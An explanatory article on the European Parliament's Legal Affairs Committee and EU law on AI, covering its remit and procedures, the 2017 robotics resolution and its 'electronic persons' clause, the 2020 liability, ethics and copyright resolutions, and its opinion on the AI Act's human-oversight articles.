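# The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) and EU law on artificial intelligence

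## The Legal Affairs Committee: its remit, powers and chairs

The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) is one of the European Parliament's 22 standing committees. Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and pass once Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text. Parliament's 720 members are too many to draft a text together, so one committee amends each proposal before the full Parliament votes on it. JURI handles proposals on civil law, company law and intellectual property. It also checks whether EU acts of all kinds are based on the right treaty article.

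JURI is a small committee. The European Parliament's *Decision on the numerical strength of the standing committees* gave it 25 seats in July 2024, compared with 75 for LIBE, the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs. Yet JURI prepares Parliament's position on who pays for the damage an AI system causes, and on whether developers owe money to authors whose books they copied. It started early, with a working group on robotics in 2015, and later had to argue with other committees over which should lead on AI. Both the early start and the arguments stem from a list of subjects in an annex to Parliament's rules.

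### The remit

Parliament divides work among its committees in Annex VI of its Rules of Procedure. EU Monitor's *Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI)* reproduces JURI's twelve items in an old version, with the vocabulary of the European Community. Several have no bearing on AI: staff regulations, members' immunities, environmental crime. The ones that matter here are

- the interpretation and application of EU law, including the choice of legal basis;
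- international law, where it affects the EU;
- Parliament's rights and prerogatives, including its court cases;
- acts that affect national law in civil and commercial matters, company law, intellectual property and procedure;
- "ethical questions related to new technologies".

These subjects were the same in 2015. The division of powers then in force came from a decision of 15 January 2014, which Parliament still cited in its *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024) when it added committees on defence and public health. But the ethics item obliged JURI to involve other committees through the associated-committee procedure, which Parliament abolished in 2024.

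The list was not written with AI in mind, so JURI's claim to an AI question depends on the kind of legal question it raises. Civil and commercial law covers liability (who compensates the victim) and contract (whether a deal made by software binds the software's owner). Procedural law covers what a claimant has to prove in court and what evidence a company must hand over. Intellectual property law covers the ownership of machine-made works and the use of protected works as training data. JURI's work has followed these categories closely. The committee adopted three AI reports on 1 October 2020, on intellectual property, liability and ethics, according to Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The item on international law allowed JURI to address even military AI, and the committee copied that item's wording into the title of a later report.

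The ethics item is probably the weakest, although it looks the broadest. An ethical principle has no legal effect until it becomes a rule, and another committee is usually responsible for that rule. IMCO, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, handles safety requirements that producers must meet before selling a system. LIBE handles data protection and limits on police use of facial recognition. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems and models, consists largely of these kinds of rules, and JURI did not lead on it.

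JURI has some power over files that other committees lead. Every EU act needs a legal basis, the treaty article that entitles the EU to act and sets how it must decide. Under the Rules that the European Parliament (2023) published in the last term, the lead committee checks the legal basis first and must ask JURI's opinion if it has doubts. JURI may also raise the question itself at any stage. If JURI disputes the legal basis, the whole Parliament votes on that before it votes on the substance. If neither committee objects, nobody can change the legal basis by amendment in plenary. JURI is also in charge of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves, and no other committee may make recommendations on it. With these powers JURI can hold up an act or force a rethink of its foundations, but it gets no say over what the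 act requires of an AI developer.

JURI recommends whether Parliament should bring, defend or join cases before the EU's Court of Justice. For example, the European Parliament's minutes of JURI's meeting on 24 July 2019 record that members voted 16 to 3, with 2 abstentions, against joining a dispute connected with lead chromate paint, and 20 to 0 for joining another case. At the same meeting, they planned to invite the EU's expert group on AI. JURI also examines candidates' declarations of interests before a new Commission takes office, as its chair, Ilhan Kyuchyuk, described in The Parliament Magazine's *Legal committee’s work goes beyond scrutiny into new legislation*. It can recommend that a candidate give up a financial interest or take a different portfolio.

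### From proposal to plenary vote

When a proposal arrives, Parliament's President refers it to a lead committee and may ask other committees for opinions, which are amendments for the lead committee to consider. A committee or political group that disagrees with the choice of lead has two weeks to object, giving written reasons and proposing an alternative based on Annex VI. The Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, then decides, and may first ask the committee chairs for a recommendation. *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) sets out this timetable as part of a reform that took effect on 16 July 2024. Before that, disputes went to the committee chairs first, and their recommendation stood if the group leaders failed to decide within six weeks. Under both procedures, the politicians who make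 the final decision have their own interest in which committee, and so which rapporteur, gets the file.

The lead committee then appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its text and later negotiates it. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file. The rapporteur presents a draft and members table amendments, which can run into the thousands on a contested law. The rapporteur and shadows negotiate these into compromises, on which the committee votes. The committee cannot hold its final vote until national parliaments have had eight weeks to object on grounds of subsidiarity.

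The committee can then decide to open talks with the Council and the Commission, known as trilogues. It announces the decision in plenary, and a large enough group of members has until the end of the following day to demand a vote of the full Parliament on whether to negotiate. If the talks produce a deal, it goes to the plenary for adoption. If there are no talks, the plenary votes on the committee's report and any amendments to it.

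Until July 2024, how much influence a committee had when it did not lead depended on its status. An ordinary opinion-giving committee submitted its amendments by the lead committee's deadline, and the lead committee voted on them and could reject them all. The opinion-giving committee could not table them again in plenary, so its members had to find a political group, or enough individual colleagues, willing to do it for them.

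An associated committee had much more power. *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform “Parliament 2024”* (2024) deletes the rule on associated committees and prints the old text in full. The rule applied where a matter fell almost equally to two or more committees, or where different parts of it did. The committees jointly agreed the timetable and identified which parts of the proposal belonged to one committee alone and which they shared. The lead committee had to accept the associated committee's amendments, without a vote, on parts within the latter's exclusive competence. If it did not, the associated committee could table them directly in plenary. It could also table rejected amendments on shared parts there. If Parliament and Council went to conciliation, the last stage of a disputed law, the associated committee's rapporteur joined Parliament's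 delegation.

The 2024 reform abolished associated committee status and gave some of its benefits to ordinary opinion-giving committees. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 57* (2025), such a committee may table its rejected amendments in plenary, and at first reading its rapporteur is invited, as an adviser, to the shadow rapporteurs' meetings and to those that prepare the trilogues. The deleted rule on associated committees was also numbered 57, so older commentary is easy to misread. The lead committee no longer has to accept anything without a vote. This looks like a net loss for a committee like JURI, which often has a strong claim to a few articles of a law led by another committee. It could once write those articles, but now it can only propose them and, if the lead committee rejects them, try again before Parliament's 720 members.

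The reform made it easier for committees to lead together. Under the joint-committee procedure, two or three committees each name a rapporteur, work on a single draft and vote on it as one body. Previously, the subject had to fall "indissociably" within the competence of several committees and be of major importance. Since 2024, two or three committees can use the procedure if they are all competent and none has a stronger claim than the others. Joint voting puts JURI at a disadvantage because it is small. In a joint committee with LIBE, it would have 25 of the 100 votes.

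JURI has already worked on AI under the new rules. Its members held an extraordinary meeting on 12 February 2026 on a draft opinion about the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *Επιτροπή Νομικών Θεμάτων*, the Greek version of the committee's news page. IMCO and LIBE jointly led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act later that year.

### Asking for a law: INI and INL reports

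Parliament generally cannot propose EU legislation, but it can tell the Commission what legislation it would like. Much of JURI's early AI work consisted of such requests.

In an own-initiative report, or INI, a committee drafts a resolution on a subject it has chosen. The resolution is not legally binding and passes if more members vote for it than against. JURI's report on AI and international law, whose title comes from Annex VI, was an INI. The plenary vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files.

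A legislative-initiative report, or INL, is a formal request for a law under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It must name a legal basis and recommend what the law should contain. It also has a higher voting threshold, which is a majority of all Parliament's members, not just those voting. With 720 members, that means 361 votes in favour, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against. JURI's 2020 report on the ethics of AI easily met this requirement, passing by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The resolution on international law would also have met it, with 11 votes to spare, since Parliament then had 705 members.

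The Commission must reply within three months, in a formal communication that states what it intends to do. It may decline to propose anything, but the treaty then obliges it to give its reasons. The 2024 reform added some pressure after the deadline. Parliament may invite the Commission to explain its follow-up in plenary, and if no such statement reaches the agenda of the next two sessions, the committee must invite the responsible commissioner to one of its own meetings. None of this can force the Commission to make a proposal, but an INL with a large majority behind it is awkward to ignore, particularly for a Commission that needs Parliament's votes on other matters.

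Under the same reform, any other committee that draws up an INL must now get JURI's opinion on whether the legal basis is appropriate.

### The chairs

Four people have chaired JURI since the 2014 elections.

| Chair | Political group and national party when elected | Country | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel Svoboda | European People's Party (KDU-ČSL) | Czech Republic | July 2014 to July 2019 |
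| Lucy Nethsingha | Renew Europe (Liberal Democrats) | United Kingdom | July 2019 to January 2020 |
| Adrián Vázquez Lázara | Renew Europe (Ciudadanos) | Spain | early 2020 to July 2024 |
| Ilhan Kyuchyuk | Renew Europe (Movement for Rights and Freedoms) | Bulgaria | since 23 July 2024 |

Nethsingha chaired the committee only briefly because the United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020 and its members left with it. Vázquez Lázara had moved from the liberal Renew Europe to the centre-right European People's Party by the time he handed over the chair. Kyuchyuk was the only candidate in July 2024, and members chose him by acclamation for two and a half years, as Agence Europe's *Ilhan Kyuchyuk succeeds Adrián Vázquez Lázara as Chair of European Parliament’s Committee* reported. His term runs to January 2027, when all the committees are due to hold midterm elections for their chairs.

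A sole candidate is normal because the political groups usually agree beforehand who will get each chair. They share out the chairs roughly in proportion to their size, using the D'Hondt method, as Wikipedia's *Committees of the European Parliament* explains. Each group's number of seats is divided by one, two, three and so on, and the group with the highest remaining figure picks next, so the biggest groups choose first. Renew Europe has taken the JURI chair each time since 2019, although it was never one of the two largest groups. This is probably because the big groups rank a legal committee below those for industry or foreign affairs.

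The chair runs the committee's meetings and has a large say over the agenda. The chair also joins the other committee chairs in recommending which committee should get a disputed file, which can matter more than the committee's later work on it. If JURI has little to add to a law that another committee is handling, it can send its views in a letter from the chair instead of a full opinion. The chair or a vice-chair presides over Parliament's negotiating team in trilogues.

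The rapporteur, though, leads that team. The rapporteur writes the first draft, decides which compromises to offer the other groups, and knows the file well enough to trade one article for another. The chair has dozens of files to keep moving and did not write most of them. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who has never chaired JURI, drafted its texts on liability for AI and on copyright and generative AI.

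## The robotics resolution of 2017 and the AI resolutions of 2020

JURI's work on AI began with robotics. On 20 January 2015 it set up a working group to draft civil law rules on robotics and AI, which included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), became rapporteur for the legislative-initiative report that followed. Her report is best known for one sub-clause, about "electronic persons". In 2020 Parliament passed a second set of JURI texts, which rejected that idea and were written much more like draft laws.

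### From draft to committee vote

Delvaux (2016) argued in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* that liability law had a gap. Someone hurt by a robot could sue its owner or user for carelessness, but only if the owner or user could have foreseen and avoided the harm. They could also sue the manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, then in force, but would have to prove the damage, a defect and the link between the two. If a robot that keeps learning after its sale does something nobody could foresee, and it had no defect when it left the factory, both claims fail and the victim gets nothing.

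Mady Delvaux's draft report, published on 31 May 2016, proposed strict liability "as a rule", so the victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot caused it. Producers would have to take out insurance, and a fund would pay where no insurance existed. She also proposed a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, and a charter of ethics. The charter contained a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The designers' licence included an instruction to build in kill switches.

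The draft went well beyond civil law. It would have required companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and what share of their revenue came from robotics and AI. It also said member states should "seriously" consider a basic income. One recital warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability to "ensure the survival of the species".

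Parltrack lists 926 amendments on the file, counting those to other committees' opinions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version that went to plenary, was more cautious than the draft almost throughout. The Commission would now choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk, whether or not they were negligent. Parliament would ask the Commission to consider an agency, which the draft had called for outright. The committee dropped the disclosure duty but added a suggestion to examine a tax on robots' work, or a fee for keeping a robot, to pay for retraining workers. Basic income became a subject for debate.

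The committee reversed one point in Delvaux's draft. Delvaux had written that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. In the committee's version, greater autonomy meant greater responsibility for whoever trained the robot, and for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". That sentence weakened the case for electronic personality, though the committee kept the clause on it.

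The text was also mainly about physical machines. To count as a smart robot, a system had to have "at least a minor physical support", gain autonomy through sensors or exchanged data, adapt to its environment and not be alive. The ability to learn was optional. The physical requirement would have excluded software such as a program that refused someone a loan.

### What the associated committees added

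The May draft expected opinions from four committees. The transport committee and LIBE joined later, with the stronger status of associated committees. The transport committee adopted its opinion by 22 votes to 5, under Georg Mayer, an Austrian from the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom group (ENF). The opinion supplied much of the section on vehicles, which grew from one paragraph to six. JURI copied some of its wording almost exactly, including a definition of autonomous transport that covered trains, ships and drones, and a warning about the time a driver needs to take back control.

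However, JURI left out the transport committee's most useful idea on liability, which was to keep the ordinary rules for automated cars that a driver must watch continuously and change them only for cars that need no supervision. The Commission would then have known where the supposed gap began.

LIBE adopted its opinion by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. Its rapporteur, Michał Boni of the European People's Party (EPP), focused on personal data. JURI included his calls for a review of the rules on robots' cameras and sensors, for security by design, and for the Commission to examine compulsory tracking of drones. It left out LIBE's demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and its warning about mass surveillance. JURI had limited its general principles to civil uses, so the weapons ban, at least, had no obvious place among them.

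JURI adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

### The plenary vote and the dispute over jobs

Parliament had 751 seats at the time, so a legislative-initiative report needed 376 votes. On 16 February 2017 the robotics report received 396, with 123 against and 85 abstentions, according to a press release issued that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017). *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in Parliament's legislative database, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. News reports used the press release's figures. The report passed on either count, but by the press release's figures it had only 20 votes to spare.

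Before that final vote, members voted separately on the disputed passages. They rejected the call for a debate on basic income, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported, and also rejected the robot tax. They kept a request that the Commission monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, and study the effect on social security systems.

In a statement carried by EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), Delvaux complained that a "right-wing coalition" of the liberals (ALDE), the EPP and the conservatives (ECR) had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". In the debate the day before, she had told members that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, and that Parliament should therefore prepare for both outcomes.

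Her opponents disputed both her account of the problem and her proposed solutions. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, argued that automation creates jobs by raising productivity and pointed to high employment in countries with many robots. That correlation is weak evidence, since rich countries with strong manufacturers tend to have both. Boni preferred retraining programmes to a basic income. Kaja Kallas, the Estonian liberal who wrote the industry committee's opinion, said a robot tax would drive engineers elsewhere.

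Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech EPP member, objected more narrowly that a basic income had nothing to do with the civil law of robots. His objection had merit, since neither tax nor social security is among JURI's subjects. But the employment committee, like Delvaux, had raised these subjects when it asked the Commission to explore a system for declaring robots and their contribution to turnover for tax and social contribution purposes. Because JURI put these ideas in a report about liability, the plenary could easily cut them.

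### Electronic personality

Parliament asked the Commission to study seven options, including the famous proposal to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members kept this clause in February 2017 despite amendments to remove it.

The proposal is easier to understand alongside the options listed before it. There might be one compensation fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category, financed by a fee at sale or by regular contributions. A registration number would tell anyone dealing with the robot which fund covered it. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed might have their own liability limited in return. If the robot were also a legal person, a victim could claim against it and collect from the fund without having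 to work out which human was to blame. Companies already work in a similar way, since the company owes the debt and its shareholders normally lose no more than they put in.

The 2016 draft of the robotics resolution proposed "specific rights and obligations" for electronic persons and a fund that could receive payments for services a robot provided. JURI removed the rights and the provision for those payments.

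JURI had commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, who advised against making robots legal persons in October 2016. She argued that a company can be a legal person because people direct it and act in its name, whereas a robot has no will or awareness of its own. If people do direct a robot, the law can hold them liable directly. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personality. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do when it suggested that nobody might be able to trace damage caused by a robot to a person. They also argued that none of the available legal models suited robots. Treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights. The company model presupposes humans in charge, and so does a trust, which needs a trustee.

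Members had raised many of the same objections in the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), the Polish edition of the minutes. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, likened the report to a cheap novel. Gilles Lebreton, of the ENF group, warned that electronic personality would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility. Pavel Svoboda, then JURI's chair, supported his committee's report as a whole but said he would back amendments against electronic personality and basic income.

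Delvaux replied that the report did not give robots legal personality but asked the Commission to examine the idea. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to discuss something scholars were already publishing books about. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, pointed out that companies have legal personality too. Andrejs Mamikins of Latvia, another member of their group, argued in his explanation of vote that the idea could help victims get compensation when nobody could fully attribute responsibility to a human (European Parliament, *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica*, 2017).

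Regner's comparison addresses the complaint that the clause put robots on a level with people, but not the question of who would pay compensation. A robot owns nothing, so humans or companies have to fill the fund, and a law that can make the manufacturer pay into a fund can also make it pay the victim directly. Strict liability with compulsory insurance, which the same resolution put forward, would close the gap that Delvaux had described without creating a new kind of person. Legal personality would mainly protect contributors to the fund from further liability, as Lebreton feared. The best argument for that protection is that insurers can price a limited risk more easily, but a cap on compensation would also limit the risk.

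### The Commission's answer

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, gave the Commission's position in the same debate. He praised the report but promised no new law. He said that EU legislation on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was consulting on liability and evaluating the Product Liability Directive. It also planned cross-border corridors for testing automated cars. He said the proposals needed wider consultation and more analysis before the Commission could draw conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs". Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was surprised by how hesitant the Commission was.

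The formal reply followed later in 2017 (reference SP(2017)310). The Commission never proposed the robotics directive that Parliament had requested, but it set up a group of liability experts. In November 2019 the group concluded that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing people or organisations.

### The resolutions of October 2020

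By then a new Commission had promised legislation on AI. Its White Paper of February 2020 outlined binding requirements for high-risk systems, and JURI wanted to submit Parliament's demands before the Commission proposed a law. This time it divided the subject among three rapporteurs, one from each of the three largest political groups. The committee adopted their reports on 1 October 2020, and the plenary adopted them on 20 October.

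| Subject | Rapporteur | Type | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, 2020/2012(INL) | Ibán García del Blanco (S&D, Spain) | Request for a law | 559 | 44 | 88 |
| Civil liability, 2020/2014(INL) | Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) | Request for a law | 626 | 25 | 40 |
| Intellectual property, 2020/2015(INI) | Stéphane Séjourné (Renew Europe, France) | Non-binding resolution | 612 | 66 | 12 |

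These majorities were far larger than the one in 2017. Dividing the reports among the large political groups probably helped, as did not addressing robot taxes and basic income.

García del Blanco's resolution had a draft regulation attached. The draft's general principles for AI, robotics and related technologies included human control, safety, transparency, non-discrimination and respect for privacy and the environment. Its binding duties were heaviest for high-risk technologies, which an annex identified by sector and use, including recruitment, medical treatment and policing. Humans would have to be able to oversee these systems and regain control of them. National authorities would assess whether the systems complied, and developers could obtain a European certificate of ethical compliance. The draft went much further than the 2017 charter, which was voluntary for engineers.

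#### Voss's liability rules

Voss also attached a regulation, which focused on the operator of a system, whereas Delvaux had concentrated on robots and their makers. He distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator, such as a hospital using a surgical robot, has some control over the risk of using the system and benefits from its use. The backend operator, such as a software company supporting that robot, continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. If both were liable, the victim could claim the full amount from either, and the operators could then divide it according to how much control each had. The manufacturer remained liable for defects under the Product Liability Directive.

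Operators of high-risk systems would face strict liability. They could avoid it only by showing *force majeure*, an extraordinary event outside their control, and not by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have to be insured. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* gave medical care and self-driving cars as examples of high-risk uses.

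For all other systems, operators would be liable only for fault, but the law would presume fault. To avoid liability, an operator would have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates, or that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions. Here too, operators could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. The presumption would help victims considerably, since they rarely know how a company has maintained its software.

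In return for strict liability, Voss capped the compensation. An operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If one incident harmed several people and their total claims exceeded the limit, each would receive proportionally less. Four people with injury claims of €1 million each would get €500,000 each.

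The caps make the risk insurable, but they are hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution, which said that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Under Voss's rules, victims of a bad accident with a high-risk AI system could recover less than people hurt in the same way by a careless human. They might still have a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but they would have to prove a defect.

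Voss's text also rejected electronic personality, stating that any change to the law should start from the clarification that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It addressed Delvaux's concern about victims with nobody to sue by making an insured human or corporate operator liable.

#### Copyright and international law

Delvaux's draft robotics report had asked for criteria to decide when a work produced by a computer or robot deserves copyright, but JURI removed the request. Séjourné took up the question again. He distinguished between works that people make with the help of AI, to which the ordinary rules apply, and works that AI generates autonomously, which might not qualify for copyright because originality is linked to a natural person. If any rights did exist in autonomously generated works, only people or companies should own them. His resolution, too,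 rejected legal personality for AI.

Lebreton, who had criticised the idea of electronic personality in 2017, drafted the separate report on international law. Parliament used it in January 2021 to call for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

### What reappeared in Commission proposals

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and two directives on liability in September 2022. These proposals matched some of JURI's requests more closely than others.

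| Parliament's request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| EU agency for robotics and AI (2017) | No agency; national authorities and a European board |
| Register of advanced robots (2017) | Public database of certain high-risk AI systems, unconnected to insurance |
| Compulsory insurance (2017 and 2020) | None |
| Study of electronic personality (2017) | No such status |
| Binding duties and human oversight for high-risk AI (2020) | Central to the AI Act |
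| Certificate of ethical compliance (2020) | None; checks of conformity with the AI Act's requirements instead |
| Strict liability for operators of high-risk AI (2020) | None; easier proof in fault-based claims |
| Clearer product liability for software (2020) | Software covered as a product |
| Limits on ownership of AI-generated works (2020) | None |

The closest match is with the ethics resolution, but JURI was not necessarily the source. The White Paper had already proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, eight months before Parliament voted. The resolution had some value in showing the Commission that a large majority would support such a law, but the basic design was the Commission's own. Liability is a better test of JURI's influence, because there JURI had asked for something the Commission had not already decided to do. The Commission agreed that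 software should count as a product, but it left out the centrepiece of Voss's text, strict liability for operators, even though 626 members had voted for it.

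## The AI Act: why other committees led and what JURI kept

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, JURI had already written a draft AI regulation, which Parliament had endorsed six months earlier. IMCO and LIBE nevertheless led on the Act, and JURI received four articles that it could amend on its own.

### The legal form of the Act

The 2020 ethics text started from principles such as human control and fairness. The Act covers many of the same issues, but the Commission modelled it on EU product law, such as the rules for machinery and toys. A company has to show that a high-risk system meets a set of requirements before selling it, and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. According to its first recital, reprinted in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), the Act is meant to improve "the functioning of the internal market" and stop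 member states from imposing their own restrictions. The common rules also have to protect health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests.

IMCO is the most natural committee for a law of this kind. LIBE's claim rested on fundamental rights and policing. The proposal banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and its high-risk list included policing, migration and border control. The Commission had also used the treaty article on data protection, which is LIBE's subject, as the legal basis for the rules on biometric identification by police.

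JURI could base a claim to lead on the Act on the ethics item in Annex VI and its work in 2020. But Annex VI assigns files by subject, so a committee that drafts a request for a law is not entitled to lead on the law that follows. The Act also contained nothing on compensation, contracts or the ownership of machine-made works, where JURI's claim would have been strongest. The Commission covered liability in separate proposals, and JURI and IMCO later worked jointly on the one about product liability.

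The industry committee (ITRE) and the culture committee (CULT) had smaller claims to the Act. ITRE covers research and technology, and CULT covers education, where the Act treats systems that decide admissions or mark exams as high-risk.

Given these remits, the choice of IMCO and LIBE is hard to fault. JURI's best argument concerned the articles on human oversight and transparency, which turn ethical principles into legal duties and do not clearly belong to either product safety or data protection.

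### Seven months of dispute

On 1 December 2021, the group leaders in the Conference of Presidents ended the dispute over which committee would lead by splitting the role between IMCO and LIBE. The dispute had lasted seven months, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). Parliament announced the associated committees on 16 December, and JURI appointed Axel Voss as its rapporteur on 10 January 2022, almost nine months after the proposal was published. In March, seven committees were working on the proposal, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022).

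A chart by a law firm, Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023), sets out the division of the proposal.

| Committee | Role | Its own part of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| IMCO and LIBE | Joint lead | Everything not listed below |
| JURI | Exclusive competence over four articles | Information to users (13), human oversight (14), transparency for certain systems such as chatbots and deepfakes (52), codes of conduct (69) |
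| ITRE | Exclusive competence over two articles | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15), help for small companies (55) |
| CULT | Involved in one article | A say in how the Act classifies high-risk systems (6) |

The environment and transport committees could give ordinary opinions.

JURI kept the articles closest to its ethics text. They did not cover the most disputed questions, such as which uses to ban, which systems to call high-risk and how heavily to fine companies. The codes of conduct in Article 69 were voluntary.

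### Voss's opinion

JURI adopted its opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, with Cornelia Ernst of the Left group voting against. The opinion contained 154 amendments, most of them to parts of the Act where IMCO and LIBE were free to ignore them.

#### General-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal based a company's duties on the intended purpose of its system. That works poorly for a model that can translate, answer questions and write code, because its developer doesn't intend it for a single purpose. JURI defined a general-purpose AI system as one meant to perform "generally applicable functions" in many contexts. A company that adapted such a system to a specific purpose would become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

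The original developer would keep some duties too. If the system might be used for a high-risk purpose, the developer would have to meet the requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, and some of those on user information and human oversight. It would also have to identify and guard against foreseeable misuse, and give the adapting company the information that company needed to comply. These duties covered all or part of nearly every requirement for high-risk systems, so Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022) understated them when it described them as "a limited set of obligations".

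Under the same article, however, suppliers of software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces", did not count as providers. This was a weakness because companies usually sell access to their largest models through such interfaces, so a developer could have used the clause to argue that it had no duties. JURI voted almost three months before the release of ChatGPT.

#### Open source

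JURI wanted to exempt open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or charged for them or for technical support. Whoever sold the system or the support would then become the provider. Voss justified the exemption in a recital by citing the €65 billion to €95 billion that open-source software adds to the EU's GDP.

The exemption would have protected volunteers and researchers who publish code without running a business. It would also have covered a large company that gave away a powerful model, leaving the duties to a smaller company that built on the model without having seen how it was trained. The final Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, are put to a banned use or have transparency duties.

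#### Human oversight

JURI made the duties in Article 14 more realistic and, in places, weaker. The Commission had wanted overseers to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do, which is probably impossible for a large neural network. JURI asked them to "sufficiently understand" what was relevant. It also required that they have training, support and the authority to act.

#### Governance

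Voss wanted strong central supervision. The Commission had proposed to chair a European Artificial Intelligence Board that would advise it. JURI's version gave the Board its own legal personality and secretariat, a second chair from the member states, and the power to settle serious disputes between national authorities with a binding decision within three months. After three years the Commission would consider whether the EU needed an AI agency, an idea that went back to the robotics resolution. IMCO and LIBE went further and proposed an independent European AI Office. In the final Act the AI Office is part of the Commission.

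Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) highlighted JURI amendments that made exceptions for research and for systems that businesses use only among themselves. JURI also deleted the exclusion of military AI, without giving a reason. It is strange that the committee responsible for checking legal bases wanted to regulate weapons through an internal market law. The final Act excludes military AI.

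### What exclusive competence was worth

IMCO and LIBE had to accept JURI's amendments to its four articles without a vote. One amendment concerned the "stop" button in Article 14. The Commission had proposed that a human overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system. JURI added that the system must "come to a halt in a safe state", a sensible condition for a surgical robot, for example. It also added an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance". The performance exception was far too broad, since stopping a system nearly always makes it perform worse.

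Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 included both additions word for word. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then kept the safe halt and dropped the exception. The final Act also includes another of JURI's additions to Article 14, which requires that when police use AI to identify someone biometrically, the two people who check the match have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

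JURI had less success with Article 13. It wanted developers to use all available technical means to make a system's output interpretable, so that users could explain decisions to the people affected. Parliament included this in its position too, but the final Act returned to wording close to the Commission's.

JURI also proposed a new Article 4b on AI literacy, which fell outside its exclusive articles. Governments would promote public understanding of AI, and companies would ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI systems they used. IMCO and LIBE could have rejected the amendment, but they adopted the paragraph on governments almost unchanged, as the summary of their report in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows, and also kept the duty on companies. That duty became Article 4 of the final Act, softened by the words "to their best extent". It applies to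 every company that provides or professionally uses an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk.

JURI therefore had its most far-reaching success on a matter where it had no special power. Exclusive competence guaranteed its text a place in Parliament's position, including an exception that the lead committees might well have refused. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the rapporteurs for IMCO and LIBE, led the talks with the Council, where exclusive competence did not protect JURI's text. Some of JURI's success may have been due to Voss's second role as the EPP's shadow rapporteur in LIBE.

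### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The committees argued again after the Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025. On 4 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments* that two committees had challenged the plan for handling the amendments. JURI had appointed its rapporteur for an opinion on 3 December, so it was preparing for an advisory role whatever the outcome. This dispute was much shorter, and by 17 December Parliament had confirmed IMCO and LIBE as joint leads, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*. The 2021 precedent probably helped, since a law that amends the AI Act raises the same questions of remit.

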